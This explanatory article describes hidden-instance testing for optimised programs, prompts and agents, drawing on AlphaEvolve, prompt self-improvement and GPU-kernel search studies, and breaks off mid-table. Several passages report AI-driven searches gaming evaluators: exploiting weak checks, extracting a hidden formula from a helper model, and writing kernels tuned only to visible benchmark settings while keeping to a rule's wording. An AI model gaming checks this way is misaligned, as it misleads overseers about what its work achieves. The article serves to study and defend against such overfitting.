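# Hidden-instance tests: checking that an optimised system has improved on a whole family of problems

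## What a hidden-instance test is and when it is needed

A hidden-instance test checks whether an optimised system has become better at a whole kind of problem, or only at the examples that guided the optimisation. Someone improves a program, a prompt or an AI agent by trying changes on some examples and keeping the changes that score well. They then run the finished system on examples of the same kind that played no part in the search, and count only the gain on those examples. Machine learning has relied on held-back test sets for decades, and the same precaution applies to programs that a language model rewrites thousands of times against an automatic score.

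Suppose a delivery firm has a program that plans van routes from a city map, a depot and a list of addresses. An engineer spends a week adjusting the program on one city's map and cuts the total distance there by 12 per cent. (All figures in this example are invented.) She may have found a better way to plan routes, or just a constant that happens to suit a city with one river and three bridges, and she can't tell which from the result on that map. So she starts again with forty maps and accepts a change only if it lowers the average distance over all of them. Tricks that depend on the one river are now mostly rejected because they help on only one map in forty, and the saving is 7 per cent. Finally, she runs the old and new programs on forty more maps that she has never opened. The saving there is 4 per cent, which is what the firm should expect in the next city of that sort.

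Each map with its depot and addresses is an *instance*, meaning one concrete problem with its data. The *problem family* is the set or distribution of instances that a claim of improvement covers, here perhaps all cities where the firm might operate. The *optimiser* is whatever proposes and keeps changes. It is a person in this example, but it could also be a tuning program, an evolutionary loop or a language model. A changed version being tested is a *candidate*, and the best version so far is the *incumbent*. The *evaluator* is the code and data that score a candidate.

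*Visible instances* are those whose content or detailed results guide the optimiser, like the first forty maps. The maps the engineer keeps back are *held-out* instances. *Transfer* is a gain over the starting system that also appears on held-out instances (4 per cent). The *generalisation gap* is the score on visible instances minus the score on held-out ones, measured on the same scale (7 minus 4, or 3 percentage points). A cruder failure is the *fingerprint*, behaviour that depends on recognising a particular test instance or setting. For example, a routing program has a fingerprint if it counts the streets on the map and prints a stored route when the count is exactly 1,204. If the system is an AI agent, the instances are tasks, such as repairing a broken installation from a terminal, and the optimiser often leaves the language model unchanged and modifies the *harness*, meaning the prompts,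 tools and control code around it.

### Propose, score, keep

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used a language model to evolve single functions. FunSearch produced record constructions in combinatorics and better heuristics for packing items into bins. Its successor AlphaEvolve, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves entire code files.

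To start a run of AlphaEvolve, the user writes a problem statement in ordinary language and supplies an evaluator and an initial program, which according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) is typically a naive, unoptimised solution. The system then repeats a loop automatically. It puts some of the better programs from its database into a prompt, a language model writes modified versions, and the evaluator runs each version and gives it a numerical score. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, under rules that also preserve some variety among them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, found the same pattern in four other systems, which differ mainly in how they select programs and what they show the model.

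The search loop keeps candidates based on their scores, and a constant that happens to suit the scored instances can score as well as a better idea. Such lucky matches become more likely as the loop tries more candidates. FunSearch typically drew millions of samples from its language model, and AlphaEvolve drew thousands. An optimiser that can read the evaluator's code can fit its candidates to that code as well as to the scores.

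### The claim as a formula

Write s(a, x) for the score of system a on instance x, with higher scores better, and D for the problem family, treated as a distribution from which instances come. A claim that a system is good at the family is a claim about its expected score:

S(a) = E[ s(a, x) ], with x drawn from D.

The optimiser never sees S(a). It sees an average over n visible instances:

Ŝ(a) = (1/n) · [ s(a, x₁) + s(a, x₂) + … + s(a, xₙ) ].

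"The new version is better" means that S(new) − S(old) > 0, but the log of an optimisation run shows only that Ŝ(new) − Ŝ(old) > 0.

For a program that somebody fixed before drawing the instances at random, Ŝ(a) is an unbiased estimate of S(a): it may come out too high or too low, but it has no tendency either way. Selection destroys this property. Suppose the optimiser scores K programs on the same visible instances and keeps the one with the highest average. Then

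E[ maxₖ Ŝ(aₖ) ] ≥ maxₖ E[ Ŝ(aₖ) ] = maxₖ S(aₖ).

The left side is the winner's expected score. The right side is the true score of the best program in the list, which the winner's own true score cannot exceed. So the winning score is, on average, either too high or exactly right. More instances reduce the excess, since the random part of an average over forty independent maps is about a sixth of the random part on a single map (√40 ≈ 6.3). With only one map, the random part can be larger than any real difference between programs. The derivation assumes a fixed list of K programs. In a real loop, later candidates build on the scores of earlier ones, which leaves even more room to fit the particular instances.

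The finished system's average score on m new instances drawn from D is again an unbiased estimate of its expected score on D, because the system was chosen before anyone scored it on them. This is true however heavily it was optimised on the old instances.

### Why two sets are not enough

Dividing the maps into visible and held-out sets is enough if the engineer scores the held-out maps only once, at the very end. But she will want to use them earlier, because a change that saves distance on the visible maps may not help on other maps, and she should find that out before building ten more changes on top of it. So she tries each promising candidate on the held-out maps and rejects those that do no better than the current version.

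The held-out maps are now part of the search. Suppose the incumbent and ten candidates are equally good, and their scores on these maps differ only by chance. By symmetry, the incumbent scores highest one time in eleven. The other ten times, at least one candidate looks like an improvement, and the engineer accepts it. Although she has never looked at the maps and nobody leaked them, the accepted program's score is biased upward in the same way as a visible score, because the program was selected using that score.

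The remedy is a third set.

| Set | What the optimiser gets from it | When it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Visible instances | Content or detailed results | Throughout the search |
| Gate instances | Accept or reject, and so a little information with each decision | During the search, on candidates that did well on the visible instances |
| Final hidden instances | Nothing | Once, after the search has ended |

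*Gate instances* and *final hidden instances* are both held out, and differ only in how people use them. If the engineer goes back to improve the program after a disappointing final result, her final maps have influenced the search, so she needs new ones for the next final test.

A comparison by Pelleriti and colleagues suggests how often this matters in program search. They took runs on problems from AtCoder, a competitive-programming site, and re-scored the programs that led on the public tests using AtCoder's private tests. By their counts for each system, 9 of 30 run-problem pairs improved publicly but got worse privately, 9 improved on both, and 12 had no change in private score. Some of the losses were a few rating points or fewer, but three exceeded 200 points. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even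 though its public score had risen. Thirty pairs over ten problems are too few to rank the systems, and the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did, but the results show that a public gain does not guarantee a private one.

### One object or a general method

Some optimisation problems need no hidden test. One example is placing 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The solution is a list of 26 centres and 26 radii. Anyone can check that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and then add up the radii. If the sum beats the old record, it doesn't matter how the program that found it would do with 27 circles, because the aim is only to solve this one instance as well as possible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of AlphaEvolve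 on 67 mathematical problems, reports that AlphaEvolve improved circle-packing records, other groups refined the published construction in the later decimal places, and a brief further run of AlphaEvolve overtook them.

A record still needs a strict check on its own instance. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited weaknesses in evaluators, such as testing a condition like positivity only at separate points. The defence is to check the same object more strictly. When they searched for polynomials with certain extreme values on a circle, they sampled each polynomial on a mesh of points during the run and checked the results on a finer mesh afterwards. For a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest body that fits round the corners of a corridor, they give a rigorous lower bound of 1.81 on the volume as well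 as their estimate of 1.84.

Their paper uses AlphaEvolve in two modes, one for each kind of deliverable. In *search mode* the target is one construction. Each candidate is a search heuristic that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. New heuristics start from the best construction so far. This often produces a chain of specialised programs, in which the early ones make large improvements from a poor start and the late ones make small refinements. The last program may be useless on anything except a nearly finished construction, which is acceptable because the program is only a by-product.

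Writing code for particular instances would become a defect if someone presented the program as a general method. The Tammes problem asks how to spread N points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The programs that AlphaEvolve evolved for it in search mode often consisted of separate code for particular small N, followed by a general optimisation procedure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known distances for 3, 7 and 12 points, and for 200 points it reached 0.2608 against a best known 0.2610. These arrangements are respectable results, but the special cases are not evidence about spreading points in general, because they apply only to the values of N they were written for. They are close to fingerprints, which researchers have also studied in optimised kernels, the small speed-critical routines of numerical software.

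In *generalizer mode*, the goal is a program that solves the problem for any size n, and the program is scored across a range of sizes. For the Thomson problem, a relative of the Tammes problem in which the points repel each other like electrons, the score was an average over 21 values of N between 4 and 500. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite space, it was the average normalised size over many large values of the prime (or prime power) that fixes the size of the space. In three dimensions this led to a construction that works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a proof, and a second system, AlphaProof, turned a proof of this kind into a form that a computer can check line by line. A proof covers every member of the family, so sampling is unnecessary. Routing programs, prompts and agents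 hardly ever have such a proof, so the claim that they improve on the whole family has to be supported by a test on fresh instances.

Another of their experiments shows how much a run on selected sizes can leave unresolved. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. For an n × n grid, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up to a whole number, which gives 2,112 for n = 2025. The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve to find a construction for all n, but their evaluator scored candidates only on perfect squares (2025 is 45²). AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for every perfect square, some of which showed no sign of the principle behind the solution. When the researchers ran one such program on all whole numbers, it was optimal for some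 non-squares but not for others.

The numbers that are not perfect squares acted as held-out instances here, and they immediately exposed a limit of the method that new perfect squares would have missed. The program therefore passes a hidden-instance test if the claim covers only square n, but fails if the claim covers all n. The prompt named the wider family, but the evaluator scored the program only on squares, so the search optimised for those. The researchers were not surprised, and note that they never rewarded the program for anything else.

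They also report that programs generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve less. For this problem and a few others, they showed it earlier solutions only for small n but scored its programs on a wider range of sizes. They call this "less is more". This is an observation from practice, without a controlled comparison, but it fits the formula above because an optimiser cannot tailor a program to details it never receives.

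Testing on fresh instances does not reveal a weakness in the evaluator that every instance shares, as one of the side experiments in the same paper shows. AlphaEvolve had to evolve a program that guesses a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to the answer. The researchers scored each candidate on about a hundred functions to avoid overfitting, and changed the coefficients between runs. The best programs still won by phrasing their questions so that the model revealed the formula. This trick would have worked just as well on a hundred new functions, because it exploited the evaluator rather than any particular function. The researchers removed the weakness by restricting the model's answers to yes or no.

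## How an optimised system comes to fit the instances it can see

Selection overstates the winner's score by an amount that depends mainly on how many candidates compete and how many instances each one runs on. The overstatement can easily exceed the improvement the search was meant to find.

### The best of twenty equal candidates

Suppose that an optimiser produces 20 candidates, each of which truly passes 60 per cent of the tasks in the family. Every candidate runs on 100 tasks, and its luck is independent of the others' luck. The standard error of one score, roughly the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one, is

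√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. Scores of this kind closely follow a bell curve, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the centre. The best candidate will therefore look about 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 9 points better than it is. The log shows a pass rate near 69 per cent, but on fresh tasks the same candidate passes about 60 per cent. None of the candidates contains anything specific to the 100 tasks, so the excess comes entirely from picking the maximum.

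The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.8 points for the better of two to 7.5 points for the best of ten. It shrinks slowly with the number of tasks, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With 400 tasks, the excess for the best of 20 is still 4.6 points, and getting it below 1 point takes about 8,400 tasks.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how large that part is. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and e the standard deviation of the luck specific to each candidate. The real share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then, on average,

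s² / (s² + e²).

If the true pass rates in the example also varied by 4.9 points, the best of 20 candidates would lead the average by about 13 points, and half of that lead would remain on fresh tasks. The search would have found a better candidate, but its log would show twice the real gain.

Candidates that run on the same tasks also share some of their luck. An easy batch of tasks raises every score, which does not affect which candidate wins. Rewrites of one prompt also tend to give many of the same answers. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 44 to 60 per cent of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and the rest was shared by all the rewrites in its round. Twenty equal candidates with independent luck are therefore an unfavourable case.

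The effect is still large in practice. Hu and Tang let small Qwen language models improve their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection items. The researchers then tested the final instruction on 600 other items. With 16 selection items, it scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the 600 others, depending on the model and the task. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The model saw examples of its failures from a separate pool, so the selection items served only as gate instances, and their content could not enter the instruction.

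On the bank queries with 16 selection items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting value, with a standard error of 0.7. Part of the reason is that most changes do harm. In exploratory runs, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites after the first improved on their incumbent, so there were many bad changes that could score well by chance on a small selection set.

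Selection also inflates scores where nobody runs a search loop. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined public leaderboards for language models. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks with 173 entries, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

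If all 173 entries had been equally good and their luck had been independent, the excess would have been about 5 points. The estimate is probably so much lower because few entries come close to the top and strong entries tend to solve the same tasks.

### A search for faster kernels

A candidate that wins by luck falls back to its true level on fresh instances. But a search over programs can produce one that does worse on them than the program it started from, because code can treat the visible instances differently from all others. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) documents this for GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processor, does thousands of simple calculations at once, and a kernel is a short program written for it. Many parallel threads run the same kernel, each computing one piece of the result, such as the new temperature of one square in a simulated metal plate.

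A configuration is a setting in which a kernel has to work. It fixes details such as the grid size, the prime number used in the arithmetic, or the distribution of the input data. An instance is one configuration together with its data. Each of the study's 22 tasks is a problem family, because a useful kernel has to be correct and fast in every configuration its users may need.

Ten of the tasks come from an earlier benchmark, *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), and cover scientific calculations such as heat flow, gravitation and Fourier transforms. The other twelve are cryptographic routines, many of them used in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. All the kernels are written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. The language models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on each task separately.

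The search starts from a plain, correct kernel. In each round the model receives the task description, the incumbent, the previous attempt and the results of both, and writes a new kernel. The evaluator compiles it, runs it in three visible configurations and checks the output against a trusted reference. It then expresses the speed in each configuration as a fraction of what the chip could sustain for that calculation at most. If all the outputs are correct, the score is the geometric mean of the three fractions,

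S = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3),

and if any output is wrong, the score is zero. The new kernel replaces the incumbent only if its score is strictly higher. Most runs lasted ten rounds.

After each round, the model sees the speed and correctness result for every visible configuration. This is far more feedback than in Gallego's mathematical account of score inflation, where a single better-or-worse answer is enough. The prompt also describes how the evaluator computes the score. Each task has one more configuration, a hidden instance that the evaluator runs only after the search ends. No prompt asks for tricks, and the task descriptions require kernels to read settings such as the prime at run time and to work for other values too.

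Of the 66 combinations of task and model, 65 produced a complete run. In 53 of these runs, the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30 per cent), the final kernel gave wrong results or failed to reach 1.05 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration. Ten of the 16 kernels measured slower there than the starting kernel, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong results. Failure rates were similar across the two groups of tasks, with 7 failures among the 21 scientific runs that had passed the visible threshold and 9 among the 32 cryptographic ones.

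After the search, Gallego measured every incumbent from three runs in the held-out configuration. The visible and held-out scores behaved similarly until one particular change entered the incumbent. After that, the visible score kept rising, but the held-out score fell below its starting value or the output became wrong.

### How the winning kernels fitted their settings

Nine of the 16 kernels were highly tuned only for the measured settings. One of the cryptographic tasks is a step in a proof called sumcheck, which multiplies entries from several tables of numbers. The number of tables, d, was 2 in every visible configuration and 3 in the held-out one, which also used a different prime. In its fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch that runs a hand-arranged sequence of three multiplications if d equals 2 and a general loop otherwise. In the explanation it wrote with the code, the model called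 d = 2 "the benchmark case". The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible configurations, but slower than the starting kernel on the held-out one, at 0.90 times its speed.

The task description forbade kernels from fixing such values at compile time. Opus 4.7 obeyed the wording of this rule, because its kernel reads d at run time and then tests whether it is 2.

GPT-5.5 made the same kind of change to a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Its kernel has dedicated code for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, the three visible sizes, and uses a slow textbook method for every other size. Gallego calculates that at the held-out side of 256, the slow method needs about 32 times as much arithmetic per output as the starting kernel. The new kernel ran at 2.95 times the starting speed on the visible sizes and 0.23 times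 on the held-out size.

A kernel can specialise in this way without any branch. In a task that multiplies polynomials whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared multiplication routine so that every thread keeps a table of 16 values. In the visible mode, each thread needs three copies of the routine, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel. The held-out mode needs 15 copies, which do not fit into the registers, the GPU's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at only 0.34 times the starting speed. The evaluator measured only the visible mode during optimisation, and the held-out mode does not appear in the model's recorded reasoning over ten rounds.

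Two other kernels gave wrong results in code that never ran during the search. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel for a task that checks whether the values in one list all occur in another. It ran 36.5 times as fast on the visible configurations, which all used the same prime. The model wrote separate code for the other prime that the task allows, and a constant in that code was wrong by 5 units in 2³³, less than one part in a billion. Cryptographic results must be exact, so the kernel failed the held-out check. GPT-5.5 wrote the same kind of code with the right constant, and its kernel ran 46.0 times as fast on the visible configurations and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one. The search could not detect Gemini's error because no visible configuration used the constant.

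The second case is a kernel that draws random samples in d dimensions, with d equal to 8, 16 or 32 in the visible configurations. Gallego reports that Opus 4.7 wrote a fast version for each of these values and sent every other d to the version for 32. At the held-out value of 24, that version processes 32 entries when the data have only 24, so the samples' statistics are badly wrong. On the visible configurations, the kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the starting one. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same fast versions but kept a general routine for other dimensions. Its kernel was correct at 24 and 17.6 times as fast as the starting one.

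Three kernels suited the statistics of the visible data. One cryptographic task adds points on a curve into numbered buckets. The points are spread evenly over the buckets in the visible data, but about 38 per cent of them fall into a single bucket in the held-out data. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned each bucket to one worker, which adds the bucket's points one after another. This is efficient when every bucket holds few points, but with uneven data most of the chip sits idle while one worker finishes the largest bucket. The kernel ran at 6.87 times the starting speed on the visible data and 1.02 times on the held-out data. Opus 4.7's kernel also relied on even data, because it used a list of limited length and a slow routine for overflows. Its gain fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times, which was just enough to count as transfer.

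The other two kernels of this type, both by Opus 4.7, suited small grids. One simulates a magnet on a square lattice. It ran at 0.96 times the starting kernel's speed on both of the larger visible lattices, but its overall score, a geometric mean, still rose by 13 per cent, which implies that it was roughly 57 per cent faster on the smallest. The evaluator accepted the change because of that gain alone, and the kernel ran at 0.94 times the starting speed on the held-out lattice.

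Four more winning kernels contained branches written for the hidden setting, which three of the task descriptions named by mistake. One task computes a standard hash function, which turns a message into a short fingerprint. Its description gave the three numbers that identify the held-out mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch that tests for two of them and for the length of the message. The kernel was 10.4 times as fast in the visible mode and 15.7 times as fast in the held-out mode. All four kernels passed, so they are among the 37 wins that transferred and are not counted in the 30 per cent rate.

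Code that singles out particular settings is not always a defect. In another hashing task, Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of the three sizes given in the description and tuned all three equally. The gain transferred, though it shrank from 1.63 to 1.06. Other kernels contain no special cases. Opus 4.7's kernel for a calculation on elliptic curves takes everything about the curve from its inputs. It was 2.70 times as fast on the visible curve and 2.71 times on the held-out one.

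### Failures that do no harm

A kernel can also miss the 1.05 mark because the held-out configuration leaves no room for improvement. Opus 4.7 sped up a simulation of sound waves by 26 per cent on the visible grids, mainly by gaining on the smallest, where arithmetic limits the speed. On the held-out grid, the starting kernel and the new one both ran at about 97 per cent of the speed the chip's memory allows, so the ratio was 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel for a number-theoretic transform, a whole-number relative of the Fourier transform, hit the same limit. Its speed-up ratio was 1.40 on the visible sizes and 1.01 on the held-out one. Neither kernel depends on the visible configurations, and both are still faster where speed-ups are possible.

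Without these two, 14 of the 16 are real failures, or 26 per cent of the visible wins. That count depends on judgement. A language model, Claude Fable 5, graded every case under fixed rules. It had to support each grade with code or a measurement that others could check, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second language model graded 21 cases without seeing the first grades. It agreed with the first on the exact type in 15 cases, and on whether the case was harmless in 18. The second model attributed the small losses of two Opus 4.7 programs, the magnet kernel and a fluid simulation, to timing noise. Counting those two as harmless would leave 12 real failures.

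### Removing the disclosures

To test whether the models would have written the four branches for disclosed settings without the disclosure, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with every mention of the hidden setting removed. Nothing else changed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning kernels contained a branch for the hidden setting. All four branches disappeared when the mentions were removed.

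One new branch appeared after the removal. GPT-5.5 wrote and tuned code for several widths of a hash, including the hidden width of 32 bytes, which a published standard uses. The kernel was 20.8 times as fast in the held-out configuration. A setting that a model can guess from public standards therefore makes a poor hidden test, even if nobody discloses it.

The disclosures did not raise the overall pass rate. Seven of nine kernels passed with them and eight of nine without. In the hashing task, the hidden mode uses the same central calculation as the visible one, so a kernel without a special branch was fast in both.

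Gallego gives more weight to a lattice cryptography task, in which the hidden configuration changes the modulus from 3329 to 8380417 and so changes the arithmetic. On the hidden modulus, GPT-5.5's kernel ran 2.31 times as fast as the starting kernel when the description named that modulus, but 0.68 times as fast when the description left it out. Gallego concludes that naming the modulus had masked a failure to generalise.

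This comparison is weaker evidence than the disappearance of the branches, because each model had only one run per condition. On the same task, Opus 4.7 gave wrong results with the disclosure and reached a speedup of 2.29 without it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's speedup was 0.54 with the disclosure and 2.17 without it. In the original runs, which also had the disclosure, these two models had passed with speedups of 2.21 and 3.96. Chance differences between runs can therefore turn a clear pass into a failure, and they may explain part of GPT-5.5's drop.

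### What reveals each failure

Some failures are harder to notice than others. The easiest check is to search the winning code for branches that test a setting, such as "if d equals 2". Gallego recommends this as a first filter because it finds every explicit branch before anyone runs a hidden test. The search doesn't show whether a branch is harmful, and it misses failures that involve no branch.

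| How the kernel fitted its settings | Winning kernels | Search of the code | Held-out speed | Held-out correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured setting, neglected elsewhere | 9 | Finds explicit branches, misses cases like the polynomial task | Reveals the lost gain | Passes |
| Wrong results in code that never ran | 2 | May find the branch, but not a wrong constant | Has no meaning for wrong output | Reveals the error |
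| Branch written for a disclosed hidden setting | 4, all counted as transfers | Finds the branch | Looks like a success | Passes |
| Strategy fitted to the statistics of the visible data | 3 | Finds nothing | Reveals the lost gain | Passes |

A final test that checked only whether the output was correct would have caught 2 of the 14 real failures. The other 12 kernels gave correct answers, and only comparing their speed with the starting kernel's showed that the gain had disappeared. For the disclosed settings, the hidden test was compromised, so it could not reveal anything.

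### How far the numbers reach

All measurements come from one chip, an Apple M1 Pro. Each combination of task and model was run once, and each task had one hidden configuration. A different hidden configuration could have changed individual results in either direction. For instance, GPT-5.5's Fourier kernel would fall back on its slow method at any other size. Even if the 53 wins were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval for the failure rate would run from about 20 to 44 per cent. There are also too few failures to rank the models, as Opus 4.7 had six, GPT-5.5 had six and Gemini 3.1 Pro had four.

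Some of the small losses may be timing noise. Gallego observed that held-out speeds on the scientific tasks could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and cache contents, and therefore measured all kernels in one session. Some noise remained on the heat-flow task. No candidate from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 replaced the starting kernel there, so the held-out comparison timed that kernel against itself, yet the ratios were 0.86 and 0.82 instead of 1.

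Noise of that size could explain why GPT-5.5's result on the magnet simulation fell from 1.09 on the visible lattices to 0.88 on the held-out one, but it can't explain a drop from 2.95 to 0.23 or the disappearance of an eightfold gain. Timing was also much steadier on most of the cryptographic tasks that Gallego checked. Repeated measurements of visible scores there varied by less than 1 per cent, except on one task with very short runs, where they varied by about 10 per cent.

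To see how much the results depend on the particular run, Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's cryptographic runs. A kernel that had transferred did so again, at almost the same speed. The sumcheck kernel failed again, running at 0.89 times the starting speed in the held-out configuration, but for a different reason. This time the code had no branch for d = 2, but Opus 4.7 had rewritten the multiplication only for the visible prime. In the polynomial task, all ten new candidates were correct but slower than the starting kernel, so there was no visible speedup to test.

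## Defining the problem family and choosing the visible instances

Whether a gain transfers across a problem family depends on which problems the family includes. GPT-5.5's Fourier kernel would have passed if its task had covered only the three sizes it was tuned for. People who run a search should therefore write down what the family includes before they start, because afterwards it is tempting to include only the problems that the winning program does well on.

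### Writing the definition

A usable definition of a problem family states what varies between instances, what stays fixed, and what makes the instances hard. Online bin packing is a good example because researchers have evolved many heuristics for it and others have examined those heuristics closely.

Bin packing means putting items of different sizes into bins of equal capacity, using as few bins as possible. In the online version, the program has to place each item before the next one arrives. Three simple heuristics are standard baselines. FirstFit puts the item into the oldest bin with enough room. BestFit chooses the bin that would have the least space left, and WorstFit the one that would have the most. All three open a new bin only if the item does not fit in any open bin.

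For a warehouse that packs parcels into crates, the definition might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the definition | Packing example | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Parcel sizes, their order, and their number, from 50 to 5,000 a day | The search sees only busy days and finds a rule that wastes crates on quiet ones |
| What stays fixed | Crates hold 150 units, sizes are whole numbers, nobody repacks a crate | A threshold that suits one crate size fails when the firm buys another |
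| What makes it hard | The program commits each parcel without knowing the later ones | The instances turn out to be so regular that a trivial rule wins |

The next step is to build a generator (a program that draws new instances according to the definition) or to collect real instances. A generator can produce as many instances as needed, and writing it forces its author to choose a distribution for everything that varies. Collected instances, such as a year of packing logs, contain patterns that nobody would think to put into a generator, but their number is limited.

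A generator can also vary less than its author believes. In *DHEvo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted instances from four standard families of mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The plot was based on 17 structural features, such as the ratio of variables to constraints. Within each of two families, set covering and facility location, all the instances fell on a single point because they had the same numbers and proportions of variables and constraints. Drawing more instances from such a generator changes the data but not the size or proportions of the problem.

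### What the evolved packing heuristics rely on

FunSearch evolved heuristics for two families much narrower than "online bin packing". In the first, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers spread evenly from 20 to 100. In the second, bins hold 100 units and sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that here puts about 90% of items between 20 and 70.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains how the best heuristic for each family works. The one for evenly spread sizes, c12, came from a search on 20 lists of 120 items. It is a chain of if-statements about the space that would remain in a bin after adding the item. If any bin would have 7 units or fewer left, c12 picks one of the tightest such bins. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be a new one. It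 therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

This is sensible when no item is smaller than 20. Placing an item that leaves 15 units free wastes them, because nothing else will fit, so it is better to keep the bin open for an item that fits more closely. Keeping bins open helps only if many items are still to come. On 1,000 new lists of 500 items from the same distribution, c12 used on average 2.0 per cent fewer bins than BestFit, but it used more on lists of fewer than 90 items.

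The Weibull heuristic, c14, came from a search on five lists of 5,000 items, and its code is much harder to follow. One line subtracts the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez worked out c14's behaviour by comparing its choices with WorstFit's for each of 50,000 items. Roughly, c14 puts an item in a bin that it would fill exactly, if there is one. If not, it uses the emptiest open bin that would have more than about 20 units left, and if there is no such bin, it starts a new one. The threshold of about 20 is not in the code, so a search for suspicious constants or branches, which exposed many of the specialised GPU kernels, would have missed it.

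Both heuristics follow nearly the same rule, and Herrmann and Pallez wrote it down with two adjustable thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most about a units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least about b units left, chosen by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For the evenly spread sizes, with a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 2.71 per cent fewer bins than BestFit and 0.71 per cent fewer than c12. For the Weibull sizes, with a = 1 and b = 21, it used 3.39 per cent fewer than BestFit and 0.12 per cent fewer than c14. Tuning took a few minutes on a laptop, while a FunSearch run takes days. Herrmann and Pallez seem to have picked the thresholds on the same runs that they report, which favours their rule. The advantage should be small, because the rule has only two parameters and they used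 a thousand lists. They concede that knowing that a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find theirs.

The evolved heuristics do worse when the size distribution changes. Herrmann and Pallez cite a larger benchmark, *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025), which found that many packing heuristics written by language models do well only on narrow clusters of instances and fail under other settings of the same two distributions. Herrmann and Pallez found the same problem in their own smaller trial, where c14 did so badly on a Weibull distribution with larger and more uniform items that its results did not fit on the chart. The two-threshold rule beat every baseline on the distributions they tried, but only after they had retuned a and b for each one. They note that with fixed thresholds it is as specialised as c12.

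### Checking the instances with reference solvers

Before a search begins, its organisers can test the instances themselves. They draw two batches from the generator with different random seeds and run several existing solvers on both. Each solver should find the two batches about equally hard, and the solvers should finish in the same order. If a solver's results vary between instances with standard deviation s, chance alone makes its averages on two batches of n instances differ by about

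s · √(2/n).

With s = 0.5 percentage points and n = 50, that is 0.1 points. A difference of 0.4 points would mean that something other than the random seed has changed.

For bin packing, a common measure of difficulty is the waste ratio,

(B − L) / L,

where B is the number of bins used and L is the total size of the items divided by the capacity, rounded up. L is a lower bound that may be out of reach. If 100 items of size 60 arrive and bins hold 100, then L is 60, but every program needs 100 bins, and the waste ratio is 67 per cent whatever the program does. A high ratio can therefore come from the items rather than the heuristic, and it takes several solvers on the same instances to tell which.

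The results in *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) can serve as an example of such a check. EoH and ReEvo are two systems that, like FunSearch, evolve heuristics with a language model. Liu and colleagues ran both on five Weibull lists and then tested the resulting heuristics on five other size distributions. These are the waste ratios, in per cent, for lists of 5,000 items and a capacity of 200:

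| Solver | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
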